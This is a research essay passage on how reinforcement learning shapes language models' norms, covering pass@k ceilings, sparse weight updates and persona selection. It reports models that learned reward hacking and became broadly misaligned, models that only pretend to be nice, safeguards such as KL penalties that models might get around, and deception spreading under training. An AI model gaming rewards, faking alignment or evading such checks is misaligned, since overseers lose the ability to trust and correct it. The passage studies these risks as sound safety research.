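The most direct evidence that this kind of training can damage a model's norms comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, when models learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's production training environments, they also became misaligned across other evaluations. These models learned to cheat by being rewarded for it, whereas in the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier, researchers deliberately gave models bad replies to copy.

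The study also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model kept hacking in training as before, but the effect on its behaviour elsewhere changed. This fits the persona selection model, as does the earlier result for insecure code written on request. It also poses a problem for the claim that divergence from the base model indicates alignment risk, because two models could cheat equally often on the training tasks and move about equally far from the base model on them, yet behave differently elsewhere.

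The post explains this by distinguishing what a model does from why it does it. A model that is nice and one that only pretends to be earn the same reward as long as they act alike. The post mentions a KL penalty as a possible safeguard, but warns that it may reduce capability and that models may get around it because it doesn't specifically target motives. It also acknowledges that no experiment has yet cleanly separated the effect of motives from that of actions.

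Rewarding results doesn't always do this kind of damage. In OpenAI's study of documents about aligned and misaligned AIs, models behaved better on most of the chat tests as reinforcement learning continued. The difference may come from how often the training tasks reward cheating, which distance from the base model doesn't measure.

### What the base model could already do

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing behaviour more common, it may not take the model far from human ways of thinking. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

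pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5% with one try and almost 100% with 256 tries. Training makes the model always solve the first problem and never solve the second. Its average score is now 50%, however many tries it gets. The trained model is far more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

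Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve, so it took models further beyond their base than reinforcement learning did.

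One reason may be that a model can't learn from a success it never has. DAPO discards any problem on which all of the model's attempts are right or all are wrong, because they give no signal about which to prefer. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, it has only about a 1.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Starting with easier problems might help by making success on the harder ones less rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Sullivan and Koller also cite the ProRL study as evidence that models can develop new behaviour when the tasks are new to them.

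Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and their results apply to the training methods of early 2025. Sullivan and Koller credit later reinforcement learning with helping models solve long-standing problems in mathematics. A base model might contain those solutions in principle, but finding them could take an impossible number of tries.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, which might also seem reassuring. They then repeated a training run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model was nearly identical to the first, and scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% for the first. The frozen weights had evidently contributed little to the training.

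One preference method left 86.5% of the weights unchanged without a KL penalty, so the penalty had little to do with how few weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is that the training text was close to what the model would have written anyway.

Some weights were counted as unchanged only because of the tolerance used. The comparison treated two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, but the rounded format stores small numbers more finely than large ones, so a weight of 0.0005 can move by two of the smallest available increments and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* corrects for this and finds that reinforcement learning left 53.8% of weights unchanged in one small model and 79.9% in a larger one, compared with 2.8% for a supervised run. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026)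 notes that updates lost to rounding can still build up in the full-precision copy and change the rounded weights many training steps later.

We can't infer much about norms from either line of evidence. The 14% of weights that changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero amount to about 94 billion numbers, and a small change in sensitive weights can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Yue and colleagues measured problem-solving, not conduct. Even if their conclusion held for conduct, it would only mean that reinforcement learning makes existing kinds of misconduct more common, and a base model can already imitate liars and saboteurs.

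Researchers could still use the same method here, by putting a base model in a situation where its trained version cheats and sampling thousands of replies. If the base model sometimes cheats in the same way, training may only have amplified an existing habit. If it never does, training is more likely to have produced a new behavior.

### Selecting a character or building something else

People disagree about when training stops selecting human-like characters and starts building a different kind of agent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* accepts much of the persona account and considers instruct models fairly well-intentioned. But it argues that their character can drift during heavy reinforcement learning, because the tasks are unlike pretraining text and the training can use as much compute as pretraining.

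Networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman performance through reinforcement learning alone, without any human examples. Reward can therefore create an agent even when the network has no existing character to select. But those networks had nothing else to build on, whereas a language model starts with thousands of human-like ways to pursue a goal. Strengthening one of them may be easier than building an alternative from scratch.

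People online have a similar argument about unreadable reasoning. One side blames it on particular training recipes. Claude models have stayed readable as they became more capable, and if a model can outperform OpenAI's o3 without o3's strange vocabulary, the ability can't depend on that vocabulary. The odd phrases may be useless habits that training happened to reinforce, and later models may have picked them up from o3's transcripts.

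The other side replies that outcome-based training doesn't produce readable English by default. DeepSeek had to add a supervised stage and a reward for consistent language to make R1 easier to read than R1-Zero. On this view, Claude's reasoning stays readable because Anthropic's training on the final answers also puts pressure on the reasoning, perhaps unintentionally. Jose's results suggest that some of the strange passages are useful. They don't show that the passages were necessary, since a model could come to rely on a phrase that another model doesn't need.

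Readable reasoning wouldn't settle the argument about character, as Google's accident shows. A better approach is to ask how much of a change selection can explain. In the simplest model, where training only makes existing kinds of reply more or less common, a trait spreads in proportion to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where p is the share of replies that have the trait, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without it. A trait that earns nothing extra doesn't spread, and one that is absent at the start never appears. If a form of deception spread without earning extra reward, either it came along with some other trait that did, or training was doing more than selecting.

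Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a more developed framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its developers, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have tested it on several training set-ups. They hope its measurements will give people a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.
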